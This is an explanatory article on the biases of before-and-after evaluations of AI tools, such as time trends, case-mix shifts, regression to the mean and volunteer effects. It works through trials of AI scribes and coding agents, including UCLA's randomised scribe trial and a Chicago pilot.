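# Before-and-after studies of AI tools in routine use: confounding, time trends and when they can stand in for experiments

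## What a before-and-after study measures

A before-and-after study compares an outcome that an organisation recorded before it introduced something new with the same outcome afterwards. In studies of AI tools, the outcome is usually one that a computer system already logs, such as the minutes a doctor spends on a note or the days a software change waits for review. Hospitals, software companies and public bodies run these studies because the data already exist and nobody has to go without the tool for the research.

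A before-and-after study measures how much an outcome changed between the periods before and after a tool was introduced. The people who commission the study normally want to know how much of that change the tool caused. The two amounts are equal only if the outcome would have stayed the same without the tool.

### The terms, in one workplace

Suppose a city council's employees report IT faults to a help desk, and the ticketing system records when each ticket is opened and closed. On 1 March the council switches on an AI assistant that drafts replies for the help-desk staff.

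The time stamps are routine data, meaning records that an organisation keeps for its own work rather than for a study. The first of March is the go-live date, the day the tool becomes available to the people under study. Some of them may start using it later, and some never will. The outcome, the quantity whose change the council cares about, is the average time from opening a ticket to closing it. Suppose this average was 30 minutes in January and February and 24 minutes in March and April.

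The counterfactual is what the outcome would have been in March and April without the tool. Nobody can observe it, because the council switched the assistant on. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for evaluators of public programmes, defines a programme's impact as the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, for the same person at the same point in time. Its example is a trainee whose income rises after a vocational course, but might have risen anyway through the trainee's own efforts or a better labour market. A before-and-after study can't compare the two outcomes at the same point in time, because its measurement without the tool comes from January.

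"Without the tool" also needs to be defined. Help-desk staff who lack the assistant may already use templates or a public chatbot. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to document exactly what business as usual involves before the tool arrives. If staff already paste faults into a chatbot, the council's assistant will probably add less than it would at a desk that works from manuals, and a figure from one desk will not apply to the other.

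In a simultaneous comparison, some people or sites have the tool and others don't over the same dates. If the council had given the assistant to half of the staff, both halves would have worked through the same March and April, with the same network failures and new laptops. Anything that affected both halves equally would not contribute to the difference between them.

### Where the bias comes from

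Write B for the average before the go-live date, A for the average afterwards with the tool, and N for the counterfactual, the average over those same later dates with no tool. The study yields A − B. Adding N and taking it away again changes nothing, so:

A − B = (A − N) + (N − B)

The first bracket is the effect of the tool, exactly as the World Bank handbook defines impact. The second is the change that would have happened anyway. In words:

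before-and-after change = effect of the tool + change that would have happened anyway

This is algebra and holds for any numbers. Reading A − B as the effect assumes that the second bracket is zero. Suppose the help desk would have averaged 28 minutes in March and April without the assistant. Then the change of −6 minutes consists of an effect of −4 and a drift of −2, but the manager who reads the ticket logs sees only the −6.

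The second bracket is the bias of an uncontrolled before-and-after study, meaning one that doesn't follow a comparison group over the same dates. More data does not shrink this bias. A million tickets would give a very precise estimate of the −6 but would not help separate it into −4 and −2, and a narrow confidence interval can make the figure look more trustworthy than it is. The bias can also make the tool look less effective than it is. Outcomes drift for many reasons, such as the season or a change of staff. If faults had been getting harder, so that the desk would have needed 33 minutes without the assistant, the assistant would have saved 9 minutes, but the measured saving would still be 6.

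A control group is a way of measuring the second bracket. Take people who did not get the tool, and write b and a for their averages before and after the same date. Their change, a − b, contains no effect of the tool, so it serves as an estimate of N − B. Subtracting it from the first group's change gives:

(A − B) − (a − b) = effect of the tool + [(N − B) − (a − b)]

The term in square brackets is the remaining bias. It is zero if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This is still an assumption, but it is usually easier to defend than assuming there would have been no change at all.

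The textbook chapter *Difference-in-Differences* uses the London physician John Snow's study of cholera to show why a comparison group matters. Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1854, the Lambeth water company moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, and the Southwark and Vauxhall company did not. Deaths per 10,000 households fell from 62 to 14 among Lambeth's customers and rose from 565 to 614 among the other company's. A before-and-after comparison for Lambeth alone gives a reduction of 48 deaths per 10,000 households. Subtracting the other group's change, a rise of 49, from Lambeth's change gives a reduction of 97, so the before-and-after figure is about half the controlled one in this case.

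The figure of 97 depends heavily on the assumption that Lambeth's deaths would also have risen by 49, from a base of only 62. If they had instead risen by about 9%, as the other company's did, Lambeth would have reached roughly 67, and the move would have prevented about 53 deaths per 10,000 households. Snow's result has the same direction under both assumptions, but its size differs because the two groups started so far apart.

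### The UCLA scribe trial

A trial of AI scribes shows the formula at work with groups that started close together. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then checks and edits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner, Vangala and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to three groups of roughly equal size. One group got a scribe called Nabla, another got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the third carried on as usual. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. The researchers constrained the randomisation so that the groups were similar in time per note, burnout score and clinic days per week.

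UCLA ran the trial to choose a scribe for its whole health system. It could have simply switched one on and watched the logs. But according to the trial's registration, which MedPath's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies* reproduces, the team wanted to overcome long-running trends, the effects of the December holidays and other confounders (things other than the tool that affect the outcome and differ between the periods or groups). The registered outcome was the change in each doctor's time per note between a baseline from the six months before enrolment and the second month of the trial, which was mostly December.

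UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the health system's own announcement, gives the averages in minutes and seconds:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla scribe | 4:30 | 3:49 | −41 seconds |
| Control | 4:22 | 4:04 | −18 seconds |
| Nabla change minus control change | | | −23 seconds |

A before-and-after study of the Nabla doctors alone would have attributed the whole 41-second fall to the scribe. But time also fell by 18 seconds, or 44% as much, among doctors who had no scribe. In the letters used above, A − B is −41 and a − b is −18, so the estimated effect is −23 seconds. This assumes that without the scribe, the Nabla doctors' time would have fallen by the same number of seconds as the control group's. Assuming that it would have fallen by the same proportion instead gives a reduction of about 22 seconds. The choice between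 these assumptions mattered a lot for Snow but hardly matters for UCLA, because the two groups there began only 8 seconds apart.

Lukac and colleagues found that time per note fell by 9.5% for the Nabla group relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The four averages in the table allow a rough check. After the go-live date, the Nabla doctors' notes took 84.8% of their earlier time, a reduction of 15.2% before accounting for the control group, and the control doctors' notes took 93.1% of theirs. Dividing 84.8% by 93.1% gives a reduction of 8.9% relative to the control group. A small difference from 9.5% is expected because the registered analysis used changes on a logarithmic scale, not group averages.

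That interval is wide. For a note that would otherwise have taken a little over four minutes, it runs from a saving of 4 or 5 seconds to one of about 43. It includes the uncontrolled estimate of 15.2%, so the trial does not strictly rule out an effect that large. The 18-second figure is an average over about 80 doctors, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. The control group provides a best estimate with a margin of error. The before-and-after figure is near the optimistic end of that range, but a reader could not tell this from that figure alone.

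Doctors using the other scribe, DAX Copilot, showed no significant change against the control group. Their time fell by 1.7% relative to that group, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so a saving of several per cent still fits the data. If the control group's time fell by about 7% and the DAX group's fell by a further 1.7%, a before-and-after study of the DAX doctors' own logs would have found a reduction of roughly 8%. A manager could easily have taken that for a success, though most of it would have been the drift that also occurred in the control group. Comparing the two scribes with each other avoids this problem because both groups worked through the same weeks. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, puts Nabla 7.8% ahead of DAX, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%.

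Even with a control group, a study may measure the effect of having access to a tool rather than the effect of using it. The Nabla doctors used their scribe in 29.5% of 23,653 visits, and the DAX doctors used theirs in 33.5% of 24,696. The 9.5% saving is therefore the average effect of giving UCLA doctors access to Nabla, including on the many notes it did not draft. The saving on the notes it did draft may well be larger, but the trial's comparison does not isolate it. For a health system deciding whether to buy licences, the effect of access is probably more useful.

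The control group's "usual care" was also not usual for every doctor. According to the protocol for a follow-up analysis of the trial, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), doctors who normally worked with a human scribe agreed to give up that help, whichever group they were assigned to. For those doctors, the baseline presumably includes notes that a person helped to write. A before-and-after study would have combined the effect of losing the human scribe with the effect of gaining the AI one. In the trial, the loss affected all three groups, so subtracting the control group's change removes it on average. But for these doctors the trial compares an AI scribe with no scribe, while a clinic might want to compare it with the person it would replace.

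The doctors had also volunteered through referrals from their leaders and department-wide emails, and UCLA Health cautions that results from a short trial at one academic centre may not apply broadly. These limits affect whether the 9.5% would hold elsewhere, but they do not weaken the comparison between the 41 seconds and the 18.

The same pattern appeared in a much larger study without random assignment. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review, describes this study of 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting, so more than half of the apparent saving also occurred among doctors without the tool. The remaining 0.2 minutes is a very rough figure because the times are rounded to a tenth of a minute, and the users may have differed from the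 non-users in ways that affected their trend. Still, the fall among non-users at a second site makes it less likely that the UCLA control group's 18-second fall was peculiar to UCLA.

### A ladder of designs

Every design for judging a tool needs a substitute for N, and the designs below are ordered from the weakest substitute to the strongest.

- In an uncontrolled before-and-after study the analyst uses the earlier average, B, as the counterfactual, and Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs can be considered for inclusion in an EPOC review* (2017), guidance for people who review research on health services, strongly discourages including such studies.
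- In an interrupted time series the analyst takes many measurements in each period and projects the earlier trend forward, which works only if, as Baicker and Svoronos (2019) explain in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, that trend would have continued without the intervention.
- In a difference-in-differences study the analyst subtracts the change over the same dates in a group that did not get the tool, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
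- In a randomised experiment chance decides who gets the tool, or when they get it, so that the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a confidence interval can allow for luck.

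## What else changes between the two periods

The change that would have happened anyway, N − B in the notation above, can have many sources. A simultaneous comparison removes a large share of them without anyone having to identify them, because a flu wave or a budget cut in March affects people with and without the tool alike. A comparison across time compares March, with the flu wave, to January, without it.

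In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. They estimated the scribe's effect with a difference-in-differences model. Both time measures below are in hours per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

| Outcome | With scribe, before and after | Without scribe, before and after | Estimated effect |
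|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per week | 28.2 → 26.8 | 26.3 → 24.5 | +0.49 visits |
| Documentation time | 2.68 → 2.57 | 2.55 → 2.66 | −16.0 minutes |
| Total time in the record system | 7.36 → 6.77 | 7.03 → 6.87 | −13.4 minutes |

A before-and-after study of the scribe users alone would have suggested that the tool reduced each clinician's visits by about one and a half a week. But visits fell by more among clinicians without a scribe, and the modelled effect of the tool was a gain of half a visit. The uncontrolled comparison would also have understated the reduction in documentation time (under 7 minutes, against an estimated 16) and overstated the reduction in total time (35 minutes, against 13).

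Some of these gaps arise because the averages start everyone's "after" period in the month when the first clinician at their institution got a scribe, while the model uses each clinician's own date. Still, all three outcomes also changed over time among clinicians without a scribe, though not all in the same direction. Following both groups over the same dates doesn't rule out every other explanation, because clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have the scribe.

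This kind of error can be serious. *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, an editorial in the Emergency Medicine Journal, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs for cardiac arrest. Before-and-after data suggested that the drugs could reduce deaths, but a later randomised trial showed that they did not, and that they increased bleeding inside the skull.

### Time trends and seasons

Organisations tend to buy a tool for a problem that already worries them, and they usually try other remedies at the same time. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call the result a rising tide, in which a whole system improves while somebody is evaluating one remedy within it. One of their cases is a programme that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston began in 1993 to shorten stays after common operations. Stays became substantially shorter there,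 but also at neighbouring hospitals without the programme, and the decline had started at both before the programme began. Across the United States, the average hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.0 in 1999. In a before-and-after study of the Boston hospital alone, the whole reduction would have looked like an effect of the programme.

A time trend makes the tool look better than it is when the outcome was already improving, and hides its benefit when the outcome was getting worse. The trend appears in routine data as a slope within the "before" period, but comparing two averages hides it. Suppose the council help desk's average closing time had been falling by 3 minutes a month since the autumn. The midpoints of January–February and March–April are two months apart, so the fall from 30 to 24 minutes would simply continue that trend. Chen and colleagues rank data showing the same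 improvement across the whole system as the best evidence for a rising tide, followed by improvement at the study sites before the intervention, interviews with staff, and finally press articles and official reports showing general concern. An evaluator of an office AI tool could look for a similar trend in staff use of public chatbots, which might well speed up work at desks that never receive the official tool.

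Changes over time can bias even a randomised study if most of the "with tool" data come later than the "without tool" data. This happens in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention in a random order. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* works through an example in which an intervention at first seemed slightly beneficial. After adjustment for the improvement already under way in the groups still waiting, the estimate pointed towards harm, though its confidence interval did not exclude a benefit.

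Some trends are seasonal and reverse within a year. Ryan (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis for Quality Improvement Projects*, mentions influenza and the training year in American hospitals, where the performance of junior doctors should improve from July to the following June. A clinic that compares autumn with the following spring would therefore make any tool it introduced in January look better than it is, and a clinic that compares May with August would make a tool introduced between them look worse. A seasonal change should also appear between the same months a year earlier, so the records need to go back more than twelve months.

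Software work varies with the time of year. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two AI agents that write and run code on a developer's instructions. They date the rollout from 5 January 2026, so using the preceding fortnight as the baseline would have compared ordinary working weeks with the Christmas holidays. Instead, they used 461 days of earlier records and also tracked, over the same dates, engineers who never used either agent.

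### Other changes made at the same moment

Other changes usually accompany the launch of a new tool. At the University of Chicago, volunteers in the scribe pilot discussed below had to attend an hour of live training before they could use the tool. Managers may also issue new templates that week, add staff to help with the launch, or start paying attention to the number they are about to measure. BMJ's *Before, and after*, a sceptical blog post on before-and-after studies, gives the example of the rule that hospital staff must be bare below the elbows. The author doubts that rolled-up sleeves do much against infection, and thinks the rule more probably signals a general drive for hygiene, which leads people to wash their hands more.

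Extra attention and resources usually make the tool look better than it is. A reorganisation or a difficult software migration in the same month would make it look worse. Outside events can do the same. Baicker and Svoronos give the example of a job-training programme that starts just as a recession begins, so that a useful course seems to put people out of work. In routine data, the effect of a simultaneous change is visible if the outcome also moves among people who have the tool but never open it, or if it moves on the date of the other change and not on the go-live date. If both changes happen on the same day to the same people, no amount of data from that team will separate their effects.

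Whether training is a confounder depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A council that would never deploy the assistant without training wants to know the combined effect of the two. If it would have trained its staff even without the assistant, it should subtract the effect of training, which requires a comparison group that received the training but not the assistant.

### A different mix of cases, and different people

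The help desk's average time to close a ticket could fall from 30 to 24 minutes even if each type of ticket took as long as before. Suppose password resets take 10 minutes and network faults take 50. With equal numbers of each, the average is 30 minutes. If password resets make up 65% of tickets in the spring, perhaps because the council has just changed its password rules, the average is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 50 = 24 minutes.

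A change in the mix of cases can make an AI tool look better or worse than it is, and the change shows in the counts of each type of case. An analyst can test for this error by weighting the later average time for each type by that type's share of cases in the earlier period. In this example, the result is again 30 minutes, so the assistant saved no time. The test works only for recorded differences, and records often lack important ones, such as how ill a clinic's patients were.

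The tool itself can also change the mix of cases. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found that once doctors in a large health network became eligible for a scribe, they saw five or six more patients a month and had about three more visits a month in the high-complexity billing categories. Holding the mix fixed in that study would remove part of the tool's effect. So before adjusting, the analyst has to decide whether the new cases would have come without the tool.

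Staff change as well as cases. New employees get faster for months without any help from software. If many people joined shortly before the go-live date, their learning will look like an effect of the tool; if they joined shortly after it, their slowness will make the tool look worse. Breaking down the outcome by length of service reveals both problems. Restricting the analysis to people present in both periods removes the arrivals and departures, but those people are still a few months more experienced in the second period.

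When Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers by years at Microsoft, they left out anyone who had been there for less than six months at first use, because newcomers' output rises anyway. The estimated gain was still very large for engineers in their first year, and the researchers suspect that some of it comes from learning a new job.

### Behaviour that shifts before the go-live date

People who know that a change is coming may act on it early. Baicker and Svoronos give the example of smokers who stock up before a cigarette tax, which raises sales late in the "before" period and exaggerates the fall afterwards. Help-desk staff who expect an AI assistant on 1 March might leave tedious tickets open until it arrives. That would lengthen closing times in February and make the assistant look better than it is. Or they might start pasting faults into a public chatbot out of curiosity, which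 would shorten February's times and hide some of the benefit.

Either reaction would appear as a change from the trend of earlier months in the last few weeks before go-live. An analyst who sees one can leave those weeks out of the baseline, or report the result with and without them. It is better if people don't know the date in advance. In the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors did not know exactly when they would become eligible for the scribe, which makes such reactions less likely.

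### The enthusiasm of volunteers

Most AI tools go first to people who ask for them, and those people are not typical. Kaiser Permanente's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that doctors who already spent more time per appointment on notes and orders were the most likely to adopt a scribe. At Microsoft, engineers who had created two or more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week had 34% higher odds of trying the command-line agent than engineers who had created none. Those who had used an AI assistant in their code editor on at least 60 days of the preceding quarter had 83% higher odds than those who had never used one.

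A stable difference between volunteers and others, such as working faster, does not bias a before-and-after study of the volunteers, because it is present in both periods and the subtraction removes it. Bias arises when volunteers are changing at a different rate from everyone else. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that firms which adopted AI early were already hiring more workers each month before the launch of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant under study. A firm growing in this way will normally be larger after it buys the tool than before, whatever the tool does. Records from before adoption can reveal this problem if they show different trends for volunteers and others.

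Enthusiasm also affects what people report. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compares survey answers before and after a scribe was introduced, with no control group. Its stated limitations include that recruitment may have favoured people who like new technology, and that early adopters may have answered favourably to please the leaders of their digital programme, since the survey was not anonymous. Time stamps are less affected by the wish to please, but a time saving among keen volunteers may still shrink when the organisation gives the tool to people who never asked for it.

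### Regression to the mean

A single measurement of anything that fluctuates reflects partly a person's usual level and partly chance. If an organisation picks people because their latest measurement was bad, it will pick many who were unlucky that time. That bad luck usually won't repeat, so their next measurement will on average be better with or without a tool, an effect called regression to the mean.

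Regression to the mean can be very large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports the costs of chronically ill members of a health plan over two years when no programme for their conditions was running. In three disease groups, the most expensive fifth of patients cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. A company that had sold a care programme for those patients could have claimed to cut their costs by more than half. Costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

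Linden also gives a formula for the size of the effect when the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution:

expected fall = C × σ × (1 − ρ)

σ is the standard deviation of the first measurement across everyone, and ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements. C is how many standard deviations the selected group's average lies from the overall average, about 1.4 for the worst fifth. If the two measurements agree perfectly, ρ is 1 and there is no fall. The noisier the measure, the lower the correlation and the larger the fall.

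Suppose the council gives its assistant only to the fifth of help-desk staff with the longest average closing times in January and February. If the standard deviation across staff is 10 minutes and the correlation between one two-month period and the next is 0.5, their average will fall by 1.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 7 minutes even without the assistant. That is more than the 6 minutes the council measured in the original example.

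The formula needs care with real records, whose values seldom follow a bell curve. Linden applied it to the health-survey scores of control-group members who started out in poor health. It predicted an improvement of 3.4 points, but they improved by 8.3.

Averaging several baseline measurements reduces the bias because good and bad luck partly cancel. If the council chose the slowest fifth by their average over four two-month periods, each with its own independent luck, the expected fall would be a little over 2 minutes instead of 7. Random assignment within the slow group removes the bias altogether, since both halves regress equally.

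Even when an organisation gives a tool to everyone, it may have chosen the start date because recent results were unusually bad. The BMJ blog post describes the usual sequence. A worrying number goes up, somebody decides to act, and the number falls back. Later, somebody searches the records and writes up whatever was done as a success. In routine data, the warning sign is a baseline that is bad compared with the same team's history. Among individuals, it is that the worst performers improve most while the best get worse.

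### Ashenfelter's dip

People also join programmes at a low point for reasons other than chance. Smith, in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, describes a pattern that the economist Orley Ashenfelter identified in 1978, in which the average earnings of people who enter job training generally fall just before they enter. Many want training because they have recently lost a job. Some would have found another job without the course, and their earnings would have recovered.

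Baicker and Svoronos describe the resulting error. In a randomised experiment, people left out of the programme by chance have the same dip in earnings as those who get in, so the bias of the before-and-after estimate is the later change in earnings of the people left out. This is N − B again, and it is positive when the dip is temporary, which makes the course look better than it is. Projecting a trend from the earlier data can increase the bias. If earnings were falling month by month as people approached enrolment, the projected line keeps falling, and an ordinary recovery looks like a large effect of the course.

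A comparison group does not necessarily solve this. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) used a large social experiment to find out what applicants for training would have earned without it. Neither the before-and-after nor the ordinary difference-in-differences estimator gave credible answers. Recent changes in whether people were working, looking for work or doing neither explained participation better than their earnings did. Adjusting for past earnings alone therefore missed much of the difference between participants and others.

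An evaluator can skip the bad months and use an earlier baseline if the dip was temporary, but not if it was lasting, because a worker whose trade has collapsed will not return to the old wage. Ashenfelter and Card found a mix of permanent, temporary and trend-like differences in trainees' earnings, and had less success establishing when people had decided to enrol. The estimate depends on that date, because it determines which months the decision has contaminated.

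Activity can also rise just before people adopt an AI tool. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, from the first work that carried its label. The number of programming languages a developer used in a month rose by 2.5 at adoption, from an average of 0.9. But activity had already risen modestly in the month before, which Quispe and Xu call a reversed Ashenfelter dip. They attribute this to developers starting a new project in an unfamiliar language and installing the agent to cope with it. The project would then account for some of the rise in both languages and output, and the before-and-after change would overstate the agent's effect.

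They also repeated the analysis with invented adoption dates a year before the real ones and found an effect of practically zero. This is good evidence against a long-standing difference in trend, but no evidence against the influence of a project that began in the same month as the tool, because no such project began on the invented dates.

### The Chicago scribe study

The University of Chicago Medical Center offered its outpatient clinicians an AI scribe made by Abridge in a pilot from July to September 2024. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared the 125 clinicians who volunteered and used it with 478 who did not, using April to June as the baseline. The figures below are medians.

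| Outcome | Volunteers, before and after | Others, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Time to close a visit's record (hours) | 24.4 → 17.3 | 16.9 → 17.7 |
| Time in the record system per appointment (minutes) | 22.2 → 20.2 | 24.2 → 23.8 |
| Time in notes per appointment (minutes) | 7.5 → 7.0 | 9.2 → 9.0 |

The first row shows the pilot's main apparent success, but the volunteers started far behind everyone else and finished almost level with them. They closed their records 7.1 hours (29%) sooner than before, while the others became slightly slower. Subtracting the others' change would increase the apparent effect to 7.9 hours.

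Pearlman and colleagues then reweighted the two groups to match at baseline on specialty, sex, years in practice, time to close records and several other measures. After this reweighting, time to close records during the pilot did not differ significantly between the groups.

Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. So would a version of Ashenfelter's dip, in which the clinicians who signed up in July were those who had fallen behind with their paperwork in the spring. These data can't prove either explanation, because the baseline is a single quarter and can't show whether 24.4 hours was a bad spell or the volunteers' normal pace. If it was normal, the scribe may have helped them catch up. The same clinicians' closing times over the previous year would do much to settle the question.

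The reweighted result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. Pearlman and colleagues note that the estimate still favoured the scribe, and they attribute the lack of significance to high variability and limited numbers. Their baseline table supports this explanation. Volunteers took an average of 85.9 hours to close a record, more than three times the median, with a standard deviation of 191 hours, because a few clinicians leave records open for weeks. With 125 people, the standard error of that average is about 17 hours before any adjustment for the baseline, so the study could easily have missed a real saving of 7 hours.

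*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that matching groups on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others, by inducing regression to the mean. In Chicago, the reweighting raised the comparison group's average baseline from 61.6 to 77.4 hours by giving more weight to clinicians who had been slow in the spring. If their slowness was temporary, they would have sped up in the summer anyway. The comparison is still fair if the volunteers' slowness was equally temporary, because both groups would recover by a similar amount. If the volunteers' slowness was habitual, only the comparison group would recover, and the scribe's effect would look smaller than it was.

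The time savings remained after reweighting. Scribe users spent 8.5% less time in the record system per appointment than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.9% to 12.8%), or about 2.4 minutes. They spent 15.9% less time in notes (10.4% to 21.2%), or about 1.8 minutes. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for these gains, because the volunteers were already quicker than the others on both measures in the spring, and a drift back towards the average would have made them slower.

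Pearlman and colleagues also found larger time savings among clinicians who used the scribe more often. The quarter who used it most cut their median time in notes from 10.5 to 6.8 minutes, while the median for the quarter who used it least did not change. But the heaviest users started with a median well above the 7.5 minutes for all volunteers, so some of their drop may be a return to normal. The same pattern would appear if the scribe really did save more time the more it was used.

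The study had no data on how complicated the patients were, so a lighter mix of cases among the volunteers could account for part of the gains that survived. The reweighting also did not balance the groups on clinicians' interest in new technology. After-hours documentation, appointment length and the number of visits did not differ between the groups.

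## How an AI tool changes what is measured

A flu wave or a new password rule would change the outcome even if the tool did nothing. Other problems come from the tool itself. It can change during the study or alter the records used to measure the outcome, and people may take on different work because they have it. A comparison group does not remove these problems, because they arise only among people who have the tool. In the earlier notation, they are part of the effect, A − N. A study could therefore estimate perfectly how much an AI tool changed the number of lines of code without showing whether the developers achieved more.

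### Updates and the version log

A supplier can replace the model inside a tool without the customer doing anything. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, quotes a builder who had seen a new model version make a whole system better or worse when "you have not changed anything". Customers can also change the tool themselves, by rewriting the prompt (the standing instructions the tool receives with each request) or lowering the risk score at which a warning appears. Lowering that score makes the same model give more warnings about the same patients.

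If an AI assistant is updated during a study, the result averages over the versions in use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that even a randomised trial supports conclusions only about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested. It notes that CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI systems, covers system versions for this reason.

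A version log is a dated list of every change to the model, prompt, thresholds and surrounding software, noting which users received each change. Negoiță, Gindac and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, followed 96 staff at two Romanian cancer centres after the centres introduced three AI tools. They recorded that the documentation assistant moved from version 5.1 to 5.2 in September 2025, and that the update did not change the types of event in the usage logs. An update that does change the logging can make measured use jump even when nobody's behaviour has changed.

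Suppliers do not always announce updates. An analyst can look for unannounced updates by running the same set of old cases through the tool every week. Each weekly check needs several runs because identical set-ups can give different scores.

Suppose the council's help-desk assistant gets a new model on 1 April, and tickets take an average of 26 minutes to close in March and 22 in April. The two-month average of 24 minutes describes neither version, so the council should report the average for each. But the 4-minute difference comes from an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. By April the staff also have a month's practice, and faults may be easier in spring.

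He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that wanted to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Suppliers released three new models during the study, and the usage logs did not record which model a developer was using. The researchers tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each release. They found no significant extra gain, but the test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. They doubt that better logs would have solved the problem, because developers took up each new model gradually while their overall AI use was also rising.

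A log is necessary but may not be enough. An organisation that controls its updates can do better by keeping some teams on the old version for a few weeks, so that both versions run over the same dates.

Different tools need separate estimates. Among Microsoft engineers who used only one of two command-line agents, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without it, compared with 11.4% more for Claude Code. They ended the study on 29 April 2026, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. Otherwise, engineers whom the company had moved to Copilot CLI would have looked like people who chose it.

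### Learning periods

People are usually slower or clumsier when they first use a tool, so an analyst can leave a learning period, such as the first month after the go-live date, out of the "after" average. The analyst has to choose the length of this period before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the length that makes the tool look best.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. The estimated gain was 46% at the level of accumulated use that developers had reached by April 2026. The 46% figure is less certain because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, and the researchers treat it as an association. Measured by months since adoption instead, the average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. The average developer therefore seems to have gained most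 of the benefit early, so leaving out the first month or so after adoption would have been reasonable at this company. That might not be true of a tool that people open once a week.

Leaving out a learning period moves the "after" period further from the "before" period, which gives any time trend longer to affect the comparison. If closing times at the help desk were already falling by one minute a month, leaving out two months would add two minutes to the apparent saving. The time staff lost while learning the tool is also one of its effects, so it belongs in the report even if it stays out of the main estimate.

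Early gains can also fade, which shows up in month-by-month estimates but not in a single average. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated a gain of 29.4% in February and 20.0% over March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be noise.

### Access and use

Every participant in the Romanian study had an account for the AI tools, but only some had a reason to use each one. Outlining organs for radiotherapy, for instance, is a job for radiation oncologists. Negoiță and colleagues therefore counted a tool as used only when an action produced an output for a patient's record, such as a set of outlines or a treatment summary, and excluded logins, page views and visits to the help pages.

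The difference between the effect of access and the effect of use matters when a council wants to apply its result elsewhere. Suppose access to the assistant saved the help desk an average of 4 minutes per ticket, and staff used it on 40% of tickets. If it had no effect on the other tickets, it saved 10 minutes on each ticket where staff used it, and a desk that used it on 80% of tickets could expect to save an average of about 8 minutes per ticket. Without usage logs, the council could not make this calculation or tell whether a tool that saved no time was unhelpful or unused.

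Use is a poor basis for the main comparison because people choose how much to use the tool. He and colleagues found that the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but they warn that high productivity may cause heavy use as much as result from it. It is safer to base the main estimate on who had access to the tool and to report use alongside it.

### When the tool writes the record

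Developers who use AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one piece of work into several pull requests. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, distrust counts of lines, commits and pull requests for this reason. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and which could not say what the extra lines were worth.

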